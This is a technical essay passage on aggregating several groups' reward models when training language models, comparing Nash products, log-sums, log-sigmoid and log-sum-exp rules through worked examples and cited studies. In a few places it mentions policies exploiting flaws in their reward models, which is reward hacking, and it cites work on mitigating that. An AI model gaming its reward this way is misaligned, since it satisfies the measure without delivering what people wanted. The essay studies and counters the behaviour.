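*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies raw rewards and concludes that designers need not tune their relative scales. That is correct, but it takes the zero point as given. Zero is meaningful for a reward that counts completed deliveries, but not for a Bradley–Terry score. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the product with the sum as an account of compromise, does not regard the baseline as a significant assumption, partly because an analyst can stipulate each party's baseline utility. This works when the utilities are fixed numbers in a table, but a stipulated number can lose its meaning each time the developer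 retrains a learned reward model.

### What the baseline could be

The groups behind the reward models do not bargain, so there are no failed talks from which to take a baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses the same problem for agents who settle on a compromise without actually bargaining, where it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. It considers two candidates: an equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do, and a "threat point", in which the agents choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions. Bargaining from the threat point can produce outcomes worse than an equilibrium. A developer has no such fallback to observe and must choose a baseline on other grounds, including how hard it is to estimate and whom it favours.

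The table applies several candidate baselines to the example. It treats the original gains as scores and includes only policies X, Y and Z. The baseline values are invented for illustration. A dash marks a policy that leaves some group below its baseline.

| Baseline | A's baseline | B's baseline | Products for X, Y, Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 10, 24, 12 | Y |
| Reference policy that already suits A | 5 | 0 | 5, 4, – | X |
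| Worst score, including a policy A detests | −10 | 0 | 20, 64, 72 | Z |
| Refusal that B likes | 0 | 3.5 | –, 3, 5 | Z |
| Minimum acceptable level | 5 | 3 | –, 1, – | Y |
| Equal mixture of favourites X and Z | 6 | 3.5 | –, 0, – | None |

A developer can estimate the reference policy's average score once, before training, by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring them with every reward model. This baseline favours groups that the reference policy already serves well, because they have less to gain and so get larger implicit weights. The policy serves them well because of the text and instructions used to train it, which is a weak reason to give them more influence.

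Sampling also leaves some error in the baseline, and the effect of this error on the players' payoffs need not average to zero. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes an example in which the Nash solution gives two players payoffs of 1 and 0.5. If the baseline moves a small distance d in a uniformly random direction, the first player's expected payoff falls to about 1 − 0.35d and the second's rises to about 0.5 + 0.17d. Taking more samples reduces the error.

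The worst attainable score resembles the "origin" of Nakamura and Kaneko. In a small game, one can read it off the payoff table. For a language model, someone has to search for the responses that each reward model scores lowest, and a longer search will usually find something lower. The search may also end in gibberish or abuse, where the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. This baseline puts a group at a disadvantage if it has one especially bad possibility. In the table, including a fourth policy that scores −10 for A and 0 for B changes the choice from Y to Z, even though that policy is worse than X, Y and Z for both groups. Ignoring policies that are worse than another for everyone would prevent this, but the developer would then have to find the best trade-offs between the groups before setting the baseline.

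Using a refusal or an empty reply as the baseline takes less compute, since each reward model needs to score only one fixed response per prompt. This choice favours groups that like refusals, such as one that cares mostly about avoiding harm. If the prompt asks for something dangerous, a refusal may be that group's favourite response, in which case no other response can give it a gain. A reward model trained mostly on pairs of full answers may also score an empty reply unreliably.

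Setting a minimum acceptable level takes a survey rather than computation, because each group has to be asked what it would accept. Few people could answer in reward points, but they could choose a sample response that is barely good enough. If the reward scale changed, that response's score would change with all the others. This method favours demanding groups and gives every group a reason to overstate its minimum. The demands can also be incompatible. If both groups in the example insisted on a score of 5, none of X, Y, Z or their mixtures would satisfy both.

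The last candidate in the table is a random mixture of the groups' favourite policies. It requires a separate training run for each group, but the baseline is always attainable because the mixture is a policy. A group benefits from this baseline if it also likes the other groups' favourites. Drawing a random person instead of a random group gives larger groups more weight. In the example, an equal mixture of X and Z gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3.5. Y only matches A's baseline, so its product of gains is 0. If the developer allows mixtures, the best choice is to use Y eleven-twelfths of the time and X the rest, which gives A a gain of 1/3 and B a gain of 1/4.

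*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) uses a more demanding baseline, the best that each group could do on its own. It studies algorithms that learn by trial and error which options work for several groups. The groups can all exceed this baseline because sharing what the algorithms learn can benefit every group. Exceeding it is harder for groups that must share one language model and want different responses from it. In the example, the best A can do alone is 10 and the best B can do alone is 6, and no shared policy exceeds both.

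### One baseline per prompt or one for all prompts

Bradley–Terry scores contain arbitrary constants that can differ from prompt to prompt. If the baseline is a policy's average score over all prompts, these constants cancel as long as the developer averages the new policy and the baseline policy over the same prompts in the same proportions. Otherwise, part of the measured gain may come from the constants. Subtracting the baseline prompt by prompt and then averaging gives the same overall gain as subtracting one average from the other. It also removes noise when training uses small batches, because each score is compared with a baseline for the same prompt.

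Multiplying the groups' gains on each prompt separately, instead of multiplying their average gains, can change the outcome. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On one, the model can give a response with gains of 10 for group A and −1 for group B, or a response with a gain of 1 for each. On the other, the choices are the same with the groups' roles reversed. If the rule must pick one response per prompt and leave neither group below its baseline on either prompt, both groups gain 1 on average. If the rule multiplies average gains, each group can lose 1 on one prompt and gain 10 on the other, for an average gain of 4.5.

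Zhong and colleagues average over prompts before multiplying. The drawback is that a group can do worse than its baseline on an entire topic, such as medical questions, if it does well enough on other topics. A developer who thinks some topics should not be traded against others could give each topic its own factor in the product.

### Negative and zero gains

Suppose the baseline is 11 for A and 7 for B, which is more than any policy in the example offers either group. Both gains are then negative under every policy, and their products are 6 for X, 15 for Y and 9 for Z. The policy that scores −10 for A and 0 for B has gains of −21 and −7, whose product is 147. Without the requirement that every gain be positive, the rule would select this policy, which is the worst for both groups. Shamsian and colleagues also include that requirement in their statement of the Nash solution.

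Negative gains can also cause problems in training. The slope of a two-group product with respect to group A's gain is group B's gain, so if B's gain is negative, raising A's score lowers the product. If both gains are negative, training to maximize the product pushes both groups' scores further down.

The geometric mean in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* is especially risky because it combines each single response's raw scores on 12 principles, such as factuality and toxicity. If two scores are negative, the combined reward is positive, so a response that does badly on both principles can look good. If only one is negative, the product has no real 12th root.

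If one group's gain is zero, the product is zero however much the others gain, so gains of 100 and 0 rank the same as gains of 1 and 0. Mandal and Gan, who measure from zero, observe that if the largest Nash product is zero, every policy leaves at least one group at zero. The lowest score is then zero under every policy, so the max-min rule also ranks all policies equally.

If one group's reward model gives every response the same score, no policy can improve on the reference policy for that group, so all products are zero. The developer would have to leave that group out. A nearly indifferent group can also be a problem. Because the product is scale-invariant, raising that group's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising another's from 1 to 2. If such small differences are mostly errors in the reward model, those errors can have as much influence as a group's real preferences.

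Sometimes the groups' interests are so opposed that no policy improves on the baseline for all of them. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) proves this for a simple case in which some people most want the point 0 on a line, the rest most want the point 1, and the fallback is some point x between them. Any move from x brings one side closer to its goal and takes the other further away, so Nash bargaining returns x itself. The same would happen if one group always preferred longer responses and another always preferred shorter ones, so choosing the baseline would amount to choosing the outcome. In other cases the baseline may not correspond to any available policy, and the developer must lower someone's baseline or leave a group out, a choice that maximizing the product does not settle.

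### Starting at the baseline

Training normally starts from the reference policy. If the reference policy's score is also the baseline, every gain is 0 at the first step. The product is 0, and the log-sum is undefined because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* sets the logarithm to minus infinity for all gains at or below zero, which is enough to rule those policies out. But it gives a training algorithm no slope to follow from there. (Methods that bargain over each update of the model, such as Shamsian and colleagues' method, avoid this because they need no score baseline.)

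Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, face this problem when training neural networks on several losses at once. In a first phase, each part of the network reduces its own loss until progress has nearly stopped. The losses at that point become the baseline, and a second phase starts from the same point. To keep the log-sum defined, they replace each gain g with

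ε + (1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κg)),

where ε is a small positive constant and κ is 5 in their experiments. For large positive gains the expression is close to g. At g = 0 it is about 0.14 plus ε, and it stays positive when g is negative.

The drawback of the replacement is that it depends on the scale of the losses, because 0.14 is in their units. At the start, every gain is 0 and every implicit weight is the same, about 3.6 if ε is negligible. The first step therefore follows the plain sum of the losses, in which larger numbers dominate. The weights differ much only once the gains are large compared with 1/κ, or 0.2. An objective whose losses are small numbers may never reach gains that large. At a gain of 0.01, its implicit weight is still about 3.6, whereas the exact log-sum would give it a weight of 100.

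Adding a floor ε directly to each gain has the same effect. With ε = 1 in the original example, the products become 22, 35 and 21, so Y still wins. If we then divide B's scores by 100 but keep ε at 1, the products are 11.11, 7.28 and 3.18, and X wins. The floor caps every implicit weight at 1/ε, so B's weight can't rise enough to make up for its smaller scores.

*FairFRESH* tests how much this matters with a very small floor. It hands out foods one at a time, so each household member starts with a gain of zero. Its objective is the sum of log(1 + g/ε) over members, which ranks allocations the same way as a Nash product with a baseline of −ε. In the tests, ε is 0.00001 and members' final utilities are typically around 10. Halving one member's utilities changed 1.5% of the assignments, and doubling them changed 0.2%. Doubling changed 35% of the assignments under the sum, and halving changed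 41% under the max-min rule. The changes under the product came from the order of first picks, when members still had nothing and the one with the largest utilities went first. Fixing the order of those picks removed all of these changes.

Such a small floor is less suitable for gradient-based training. A group with a gain of 0 would have an implicit weight of 100,000. Raising its gain to 0.01 would add as much to the log-sum as multiplying another group's gain by 1,001, so the first updates could mostly go toward tiny and possibly spurious improvements. A developer could instead train on another objective until every group has a positive gain, then switch to the exact log-sum. Or the developer could give each group its own floor, such as 1% of the standard deviation of its scores under the reference policy. Each floor then scales with that group's scores, so the rule is scale-invariant again,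 but only because the developer now estimates a unit for each reward model from the data.

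## Logarithmic rules that still depend on scale

The exact log-sum ranks policies the same way when each reward model is rescaled separately, but only because it takes the logarithms of the gains directly. Two other published rules for combining reward models also use logarithms, but both put the scores through an exponential first, so rescaling a model does more than add a constant to every policy's total. One rule adds the logarithms of probabilities computed from the scores, and the other takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

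### Adding log-probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train the policy on

u(x, y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i^ref(x)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, and r_i^ref(x) is the score that reward model i gives to a reference response to the same prompt. The reference response sets a standard of quality and need not be typical of the reference policy.

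The formula follows from a goal for training. Wang and colleagues call a response "good" if people would prefer it to the reference response, which has probability σ(r − r^ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. They want the trained model to respond as the reference policy would if only its good responses were kept. By Bayes' rule, each response should then have a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) times its probability of being good. Training with a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(u/β). With β = 1, the two agree if u = log σ(r − r^ref). Other values of β make the filter stricter or more lenient.

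With several reward models, the goal becomes a response that is good by every model's criterion. The models give only separate probabilities, so Wang and colleagues assume that the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. The probability that the response meets every criterion is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The assumption fails when two reward models overlap. If both measured the same property, a response with a 50% chance of being good would be treated as having a 25% chance.

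The total is therefore the logarithm of a product, as in the log-sum, but the factors are probabilities instead of gains. The total is computed for each response and then averaged, whereas the Nash product multiplies averages.

Two examples from Wang and colleagues, both with β = 1, show how training on transformed scores differs from training on raw scores. In the first, people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10, although both are nearly always good, compared with 1.01 for the transformed score. In the second example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on it favours neither, whereas training on the sum of transformed scores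 favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

The implicit weight of each reward is the slope of log σ(z), which is 1 − σ(z), the probability that people would prefer the reference response. It is close to 1 when the reward is far below the reference, 1/2 at the reference and close to 0 far above it. Like the log-sum, the rule gives more weight to rewards that are doing badly, but its weights never exceed 1, whereas the log-sum's weight, 1/g, grows without limit as the gain g approaches zero.

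### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They used Anthropic's public datasets, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and fitted a reward model with 220 million parameters to half of each dataset. They then trained the policy for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. For comparison, they tried weighted sums of the raw scores with nine weights and kept the best. A response won if a larger reward model, not used for training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

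The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. It also did better without any training, when the researchers drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage near the starting model mainly to the requirement that a response score well on both rewards, because a model that has changed little has had little opportunity to exploit flaws in its reward models. The advantage was much larger far from the starting model, because the weighted sum led the policy to exploit those flaws. In separate runs with a single reward, the transformation also reduced the policy's tendency to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw scores encouraged.

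The measure of success suits the rule because it counts only responses that do well on both properties. The larger reward model was also trained on the same datasets as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

The references also had to be chosen, and they serve much the same purpose as weights. A higher reference gives a reward more influence because more responses fall short of it. For selecting among sampled responses, equal weights had worked best in the weighted sum, so Wang and colleagues set both references at the starting model's median. For reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They acknowledge that these choices are probably not optimal.

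Later results are more mixed. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Google's Gemma2-2B on a single reward and had another language model compare the resulting policies with the starting model. After adjustment for length, the log-sigmoid policy won 47.6% of comparisons, against 0.1% for a policy trained on the raw score. It avoided collapse but did slightly worse than the starting model, although without the adjustment it won 53.8%. Using σ without the logarithm raised the adjusted figure to 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, and log σ has an upper limit but no lower one. Their experiment does not test how well either transformation combines several rewards.

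*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) combines a helpfulness score r_HE with a harmlessness score r_HA and transforms only r_HA. With the settings that worked best, a negative r_HA counts double and a positive one becomes log(r_HA + 1). Against a model trained on the plain sum, the resulting model won 75% of non-tied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

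The logarithm contributed little to this result. Removing it made harmlessness slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better, while removing the double penalty severely reduced helpfulness. The 1 inside the logarithm is in the units of the score, like the floors added to gains in the log-sum, so this transformation also depends on scale.

### How rescaling affects the log-sigmoid

Adding a different constant to each reward model's scores doesn't change the result of the log-sigmoid rule, even when the constants vary by prompt, because the reference response's score shifts by the same amount. Wang and colleagues tested how much the reference matters by setting it to 0 for every prompt, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the raw score. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ made no difference, as expected, because a constant for each prompt cancels in training.

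Rescaling one model's scores separately changes the rule, increasing that model's influence when responses score well below the reference and reducing it when they score well above. At 5 points below the reference, log σ is −5.007, almost the same as the score. If every model scores all responses that far below, the rule is close to a plain sum, and multiplying one model's scores by 10 gives that model about 10 times the influence. At 5 points above, log σ is −0.007, and multiplying the scores by 10 brings it so close to 0 that the model has almost no influence.

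Wang and colleagues' derivation requires σ(r − r^ref) to be the actual probability that people prefer the response, which is true only in the units that fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces, and they do not claim scale invariance. A classifier trained on good-or-bad labels also gives a probability, and they derive the corresponding rule for it. A length penalty whose size a designer picked does not give a probability, so the derivation does not justify adding its log-sigmoid to the total.

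Even with correctly fitted scores, the unit reflects how consistently people choose. In the earlier example, the two groups have identical values, but B's errors are twice as large as A's. Far below the reference, B has half as much influence as A, as in a plain sum. For a response that is 4 points above the reference on A's scale and 2 points above on B's, B has about 3.3 times as much influence as A. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is a response that each group's annotators would probably choose, because B's choices are harder to predict, but it is a distortion if the aim is to treat equal benefits equally.

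### The logarithm of an average of exponentials

The other rule comes from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. It combines the rewards of n people or groups into

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log((e^(αr_1) + e^(αr_2) + … + e^(αr_n)) / n),

with the plain average as the definition at α = 0. This is known as a log-sum-exp rule. Group i's implicit weight is its share of the sum of exponentials, e^(αr_i) / Σ_j e^(αr_j). When α is negative, lower rewards get larger weights. At α = −1, a group whose reward is 3 points lower than another's gets about 20 times the weight.

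The combined reward approaches the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards plus infinity. For negative α it exceeds the lowest reward by at most log(n)/|α|, which is 0.69 for two groups at α = −1. Suppose X, Y and Z from the example are three responses to one prompt, with the gains as rewards. At α = 0 the combined rewards of X and Y are their averages, 5.5 and 5, so X wins. At α = −0.1 they are 4.52 and 4.95, so Y wins.

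The paper bases the rule on six axioms for ranking lists of rewards:

- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward and leaving the others alone makes the list better.
- Symmetry: people's names do not matter.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- Independence of unconcerned people: someone whose reward is the same in two lists does not affect how they compare.
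- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, makes the list better.
- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards does not change the ranking.

The argument resembles Moulin's derivation of the power means, except that the ranking must stay the same when the same constant is added to every reward, instead of when every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor. The rule must again compare sums of a function of each reward, but the function must now be linear or exponential instead of a power or a logarithm. Skiadas (2016), in *Scale or Translation Invariant Additive Preferences*, proves the two corresponding results for preferences over uncertain payoffs.

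The paper states translation independence with a separate constant for each person, but only the plain average satisfies this version. For any other α, adding c_i to person i's rewards multiplies that person's term by e^(αc_i), which acts as a weight. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules out the average, which is indifferent to transfers that reduce inequality, and any positive α, which favours inequality. The axioms together therefore single out the rules with a negative α, provided that translation independence uses the same constant for everyone.

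Bradley–Terry scores need more protection than that because each reward model's zero is arbitrary and can vary by prompt. In the example at α = −1, the combined rewards are 1.69 for X, 4.57 for Y and 2.67 for Z. Adding 10 to all of B's scores changes these to 10.38, 6.69 and 2.69, so X wins instead of Y. A developer could prevent this by first subtracting a reference score from each reward, as Wang and colleagues do.

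Even rescaling all the rewards by the same factor can change the ranking, which doesn't happen with a weighted sum. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying α by c, so the same α can give a rule close to the average for one set of reward models and close to the minimum for another. In the example, dividing all the scores by 100 changes the choice at α = −1 from Y to X, the winner under the plain average.

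The paper mentions dividing each reward by its minimum as a possible extension. This would cancel the effect of rescaling each reward separately, but it makes sense only if the minimum is positive. A reward that runs from −2 to 4 would run from 1 to −2 after the division, so the best response would become the worst. The division would also make the result depend on where each reward's zero is set.

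The scale has a clearer meaning if e^r is proportional to the probability that a person would choose a response. The paper proves that if the constant of proportionality is also the same for everyone, the rule amounts to a power mean of people's choice probabilities. A labeler could still exploit the scale. In one of the paper's examples, one labeler gives the first of two answers a 60% chance of being better, and everyone else gives it 20%. In the limit where the power mean becomes the minimum, the combined probability for the first answer is one third. The labeler can raise it to 60% by claiming about 87%, which stretches the gap between their rewards for the two answers by a factor of about 4.6. The paper proposes charging labelers for the effect of their reports on others, so that honesty becomes the best strategy.

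The paper also describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts with rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, but it shows sample summaries for five values of α instead of measuring which value worked best. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *APPA* (2026) replace the single α with group-specific weights that change during training.

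### The three rules on one example

The next table compares the rules on X, Y and Z, again treated as three responses to one prompt. The log-sum uses baselines of 0. The log-sigmoid appears twice, first with reference responses that score 0 for both groups and then with better ones that score 12 for A and 8 for B. Each cell lists the totals for X, Y and Z in that order, followed by the response the rule chooses. When B's scores are multiplied by 10, so are B's baseline and reference scores.

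| Rule | Original scores | B's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum of gains | 2.30, 3.18, 2.48: Y | 4.61, 5.48, 4.79: Y |
| Log-sigmoid, references at 0 and 0 | −0.313, −0.021, −0.129: Y | −0.0001, −0.0025, −0.1269: X |
| Log-sigmoid, references at 12 and 8 | −9.13, −10.02, −12.13: X | −72.13, −46.00, −30.00: Z |
| Log-sum-exp, α = −1 | 1.69, 4.57, 2.67: Y | 10.00, 6.69, 2.69: X |

With the low references, every response is better than the reference for both groups. Enlarging B's scores makes B look almost completely satisfied, so the log-sigmoid switches to A's favourite, X. With the high references, every response falls short, and the same change makes B's shortfalls outweigh A's, so the choice moves from X to B's favourite, Z, as it does under the plain sum. The log-sum-exp rule switches to X because A's reward is now no higher than B's under any response.

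## Training a model on a product or a log-sum

X, Y and Z were single responses in the last table but policies in earlier examples. This makes no difference for a weighted sum, because averaging the groups' scores over responses before or after adding them gives the same total. For a product, averaging before multiplying can give a different result from averaging after, so a developer has to choose the order before training starts.

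### Multiplying averages or averaging products

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. Response P has a gain of 1 for group A and 0 for group B, Q has 0 for A and 1 for B, and R has 0.3 for both. A policy that gives P half the time and Q the other half has an average gain of 0.5 for each group.

Policy-level combination multiplies these averages, so the mixture scores 0.25, more than R's 0.09. Response-level combination multiplies the gains for each response and then averages the products. The product is 0 for both P and Q, so the mixture scores 0 and R scores higher. With two groups, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the gains. The covariance in the mixture is −0.25 because one group gains exactly when the other doesn't.

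Only the policy-level version is Nash's solution. His bargainers can agree on a lottery and value it by its expected utility, so his product multiplies expected gains. By that standard, response-level training gives a worse result here, because it leads to R, which gives each group 0.3, while the mixture would give each group 0.5 on average.

The response-level version, known as "expected scalarized returns", can still be the right choice. Kim and colleagues write that it generally suits cases where the result of a single run matters most, while the policy-level version, "scalarized expected returns", suits policies that run many times while rewards accumulate. The response-level version would therefore fit a model that drafts one public statement for two hostile groups, and the policy-level version a chatbot that answers the same people every day. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective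 Reinforcement Learning* uses the response-level version to avoid calling a policy fair when every run is unfair to someone.

Rescaling the reward models separately doesn't change the rankings in either version, because multiplying B's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10. At the policy level, the baseline only has to make the average gain positive, but at the response level it has to make every response's gain positive for every group, or two losses can multiply to a positive reward. The reference policy's average score doesn't meet the response-level requirement, because many of that policy's own responses fall below it.

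### The gradient of the log-sum

Training adjusts a model's parameters along a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. The slope of log g is 1/g, so the gradient of the policy-level log-sum is

∇g_1(π)/g_1(π) + ∇g_2(π)/g_2(π) + … + ∇g_n(π)/g_n(π).

Each reward's gradient appears divided by that group's current gain. A standard result in reinforcement learning says that the gradient of an average score is the average of r_i(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), which means making each response more likely in proportion to its score. Substituting this into the formula shows that a log-sum update is the ordinary update for a single reward,

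r_1(x, y)/g_1(π) + r_2(x, y)/g_2(π) + … + r_n(x, y)/g_n(π).

This is a weighted sum with the implicit weights from Nash's rule, which the developer recalculates as the gains change. The raw product's gradient is the same vector multiplied by N(π), so only its length differs. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) generalizes this to any smooth concave function of several average rewards, where each reward's weight is the function's slope with respect to that reward's average.

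With P, Q and R, suppose the policy gives P 80% of the time and Q 20%. The gain is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the weights are 1.25 for A and 5 for B. P is then worth 1.25 and Q is worth 5, so training shifts probability towards Q. Once the policy gives P and Q half the time each, both weights are 2. P and Q are then worth 2 each and R only 1.2, so the policy stays where it is.

A developer has to estimate each group's gain from a batch of responses. Even if the estimated gain is unbiased, its reciprocal, which is used as the group's weight, is too high on average, because an underestimate raises the reciprocal by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Suppose a group's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and its true gain is 0.1. With 1,000 responses, the average weight is about 10% too high. With 100 responses, the estimated gain is negative about 16% of the time, and a negative weight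 trains the model to lower that group's score. At a gain of 1, the bias with 1,000 responses is only about 0.1%. These errors are therefore largest early in training, when gains are small and the weights matter most.

*Joint Optimization* proves that its own estimator, which puts batch averages into the weights, has this kind of bias. Larger batches reduce the bias. Averaging the gains over many recent steps does too, but those averages lag behind the policy. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses multi-level Monte Carlo, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It uses the large batches to measure how the estimate changes with batch size and to correct the small-batch estimates. The average number of samples drawn grows only with the logarithm of the batch size whose bias the method matches. Getting within ε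 of the best policy then takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

### Adding the KL penalty

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes RLHF as a way to combine two preferences, one from the reward and one from the reference policy. The coefficient β sets their relative weight, so a rule whose ranking of policies by reward alone doesn't depend on the reward's units may depend on them once the KL penalty is subtracted.

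The log-sum keeps its scale invariance. Multiplying B's scores by c adds log c to every policy's total and leaves the penalty alone, so the same policy wins at the same β. The raw product does not, because

c · N(π) − β · KL = c · (N(π) − (β/c) · KL).

With a product, multiplying one group's scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose X has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy and Y has 4. With β = 5, the penalized products are 5 for X and 4 for Y, so X scores higher. If B's scores grow tenfold, the penalized products become 95 and 220, and Y scores higher. With the log-sum and β = 0.4, the penalized totals are 1.90 for X and 1.58 for Y before the change, and 4.21 and 3.88 after it, so X scores higher in both cases.

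This problem is milder than the one with a weighted sum. The change doesn't shift influence between groups, and the developer can undo it by multiplying β by c, though someone has to notice it first. With the log-sum, β also keeps its meaning when the reward models are retrained. A 1% rise in one group's gain adds about 0.01 to the total, so at β = 0.1 it offsets the penalty for about 0.1 more KL divergence.

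The best policy under the penalized log-sum has a familiar form. As without the penalty, the policy that maximizes this objective also maximizes the weighted sum with its own implicit weights, now minus the penalty. The exact solution for a single reward then gives

π*(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^((r_1(x, y)/g_1(π*) + … + r_n(x, y)/g_n(π*))/β).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so a developer can't compute it directly and has to adjust the weights and the policy together. The response-level log-sum is easier. Its best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) times the 1/β power of the product of that response's gains. Multiplying one group's gains by c multiplies all these numbers by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized to sum to 1.

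### What GRPO's standardization changes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. The "group" in its name is a set of responses to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people. *Think Natively* (2025) gives the central formula. The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and converts each score into an advantage:

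advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The next table gives the advantages X, Y and Z would have under different ways of combining the two groups' gains, if they were the three responses GRPO sampled for one prompt.

| Combined score | Original scores | B's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
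| Sum | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 | −1.31, 0.19, 1.12 |
| Product | −0.86, 1.40, −0.54 | −0.86, 1.40, −0.54 |
| Log-sum | −0.93, 1.39, −0.45 | −0.93, 1.39, −0.45 |

Subtracting the mean removes the constant added to the log-sum, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 10 from the product. *GeoVLMath* (2025) writes out the full GRPO objective, in which the KL penalty is outside the advantage and has its own coefficient β. The factor of 10 therefore does not change the strength of the penalty, and the raw product becomes scale-invariant even with a KL penalty. Standardization does not make the plain sum scale-invariant, because it rescales the total after the rewards are added and cannot correct the balance between them.

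Standardization gives a prompt whose responses have nearly equal products as much weight as one whose responses have very different products, so small errors in the reward models can produce full-sized advantages. If every sampled response has a product of 0, as when the model produces only P and Q, the advantages carry no information and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO can also train a model on the policy-level log-sum. The developer estimates each group's gain over many prompts, adds the scores with weights 1/g_i, and standardizes the total. The weights already cancel any rescaling of the scores, and after standardization only their ratio matters. But dividing by a different standard deviation on each prompt changes how much each prompt counts, so the resulting policy no longer exactly maximizes the penalized log-sum.

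### How hard the search is

The response-level product can be hard to maximize even when the rewards are known perfectly. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that acts over many steps, each of which adds to every user's total reward. It proves that finding the policy with the highest expected geometric mean of these totals is APX-hard. This means that, for some constant factor, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy within that factor of the best one, unless P = NP.

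The proof uses an agent that sees items one at a time and gives each to one of several people. Finding the policy with the best geometric mean would solve the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which was already known to be APX-hard. The policy-level version has efficient algorithms because it depends only on average totals. Tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets an item has the same effect on those averages as cutting the item in half.

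The response-level version also requires memory. In one of the paper's examples, chance first gives 1 point to one of n users, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out while all the others get 1 point. An agent that remembers who was lucky can leave that person out, so that everyone ends with 1 point and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that sees only the current state guesses correctly one time in n, and someone ends with 0 whenever it guesses wrong, so its expected geometric mean is 1/n. (A language model has some of this memory built in, because the conversation so far is part of its input.)

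The paper therefore adapts Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action in each state. Each entry in the adapted table holds a separate estimate for every user. The agent adds these estimates to what each user has already received and picks the action whose totals have the highest Nash product. The paper proves that the table converges, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

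In a simulated taxi service, with one reward for each pair of origin and destination, this algorithm reached the highest average geometric mean. The best weighted sum did worst, since no weights led the taxi to serve every route. Optimizing one route for 227 steps and then moving to the next came close, but required a separate search to find the number 227. In a second environment, where the agent gathered gold, gems and swords, a weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent gathered about the same mix as before.

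### Guarantees when the rewards are estimates

Reward models for people's preferences are never exact, so Zhong and colleagues analyse how much data the Nash product needs. Their method first pools everyone's comparisons to estimate a separate reward for each party, and works out a range of rewards consistent with the data. It then scores each policy by the lowest Nash product that any rewards in this range would give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimistic scoring prevents a policy from winning merely because there is little data about its responses.

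With n comparisons from each of M parties, the loss in the geometric mean, compared with the best policy, is with probability 1 − δ at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

d is the number of features that describe a response, and r is the smaller number of combinations of features that the parties care about. C* is large when the data cover the best policy's responses poorly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The middle term shrinks as M grows, because all the parties help to identify the features that matter. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below C* · √(r/n) in the worst case. When there are many parties, their guarantee is above this limit by a factor of about √r.

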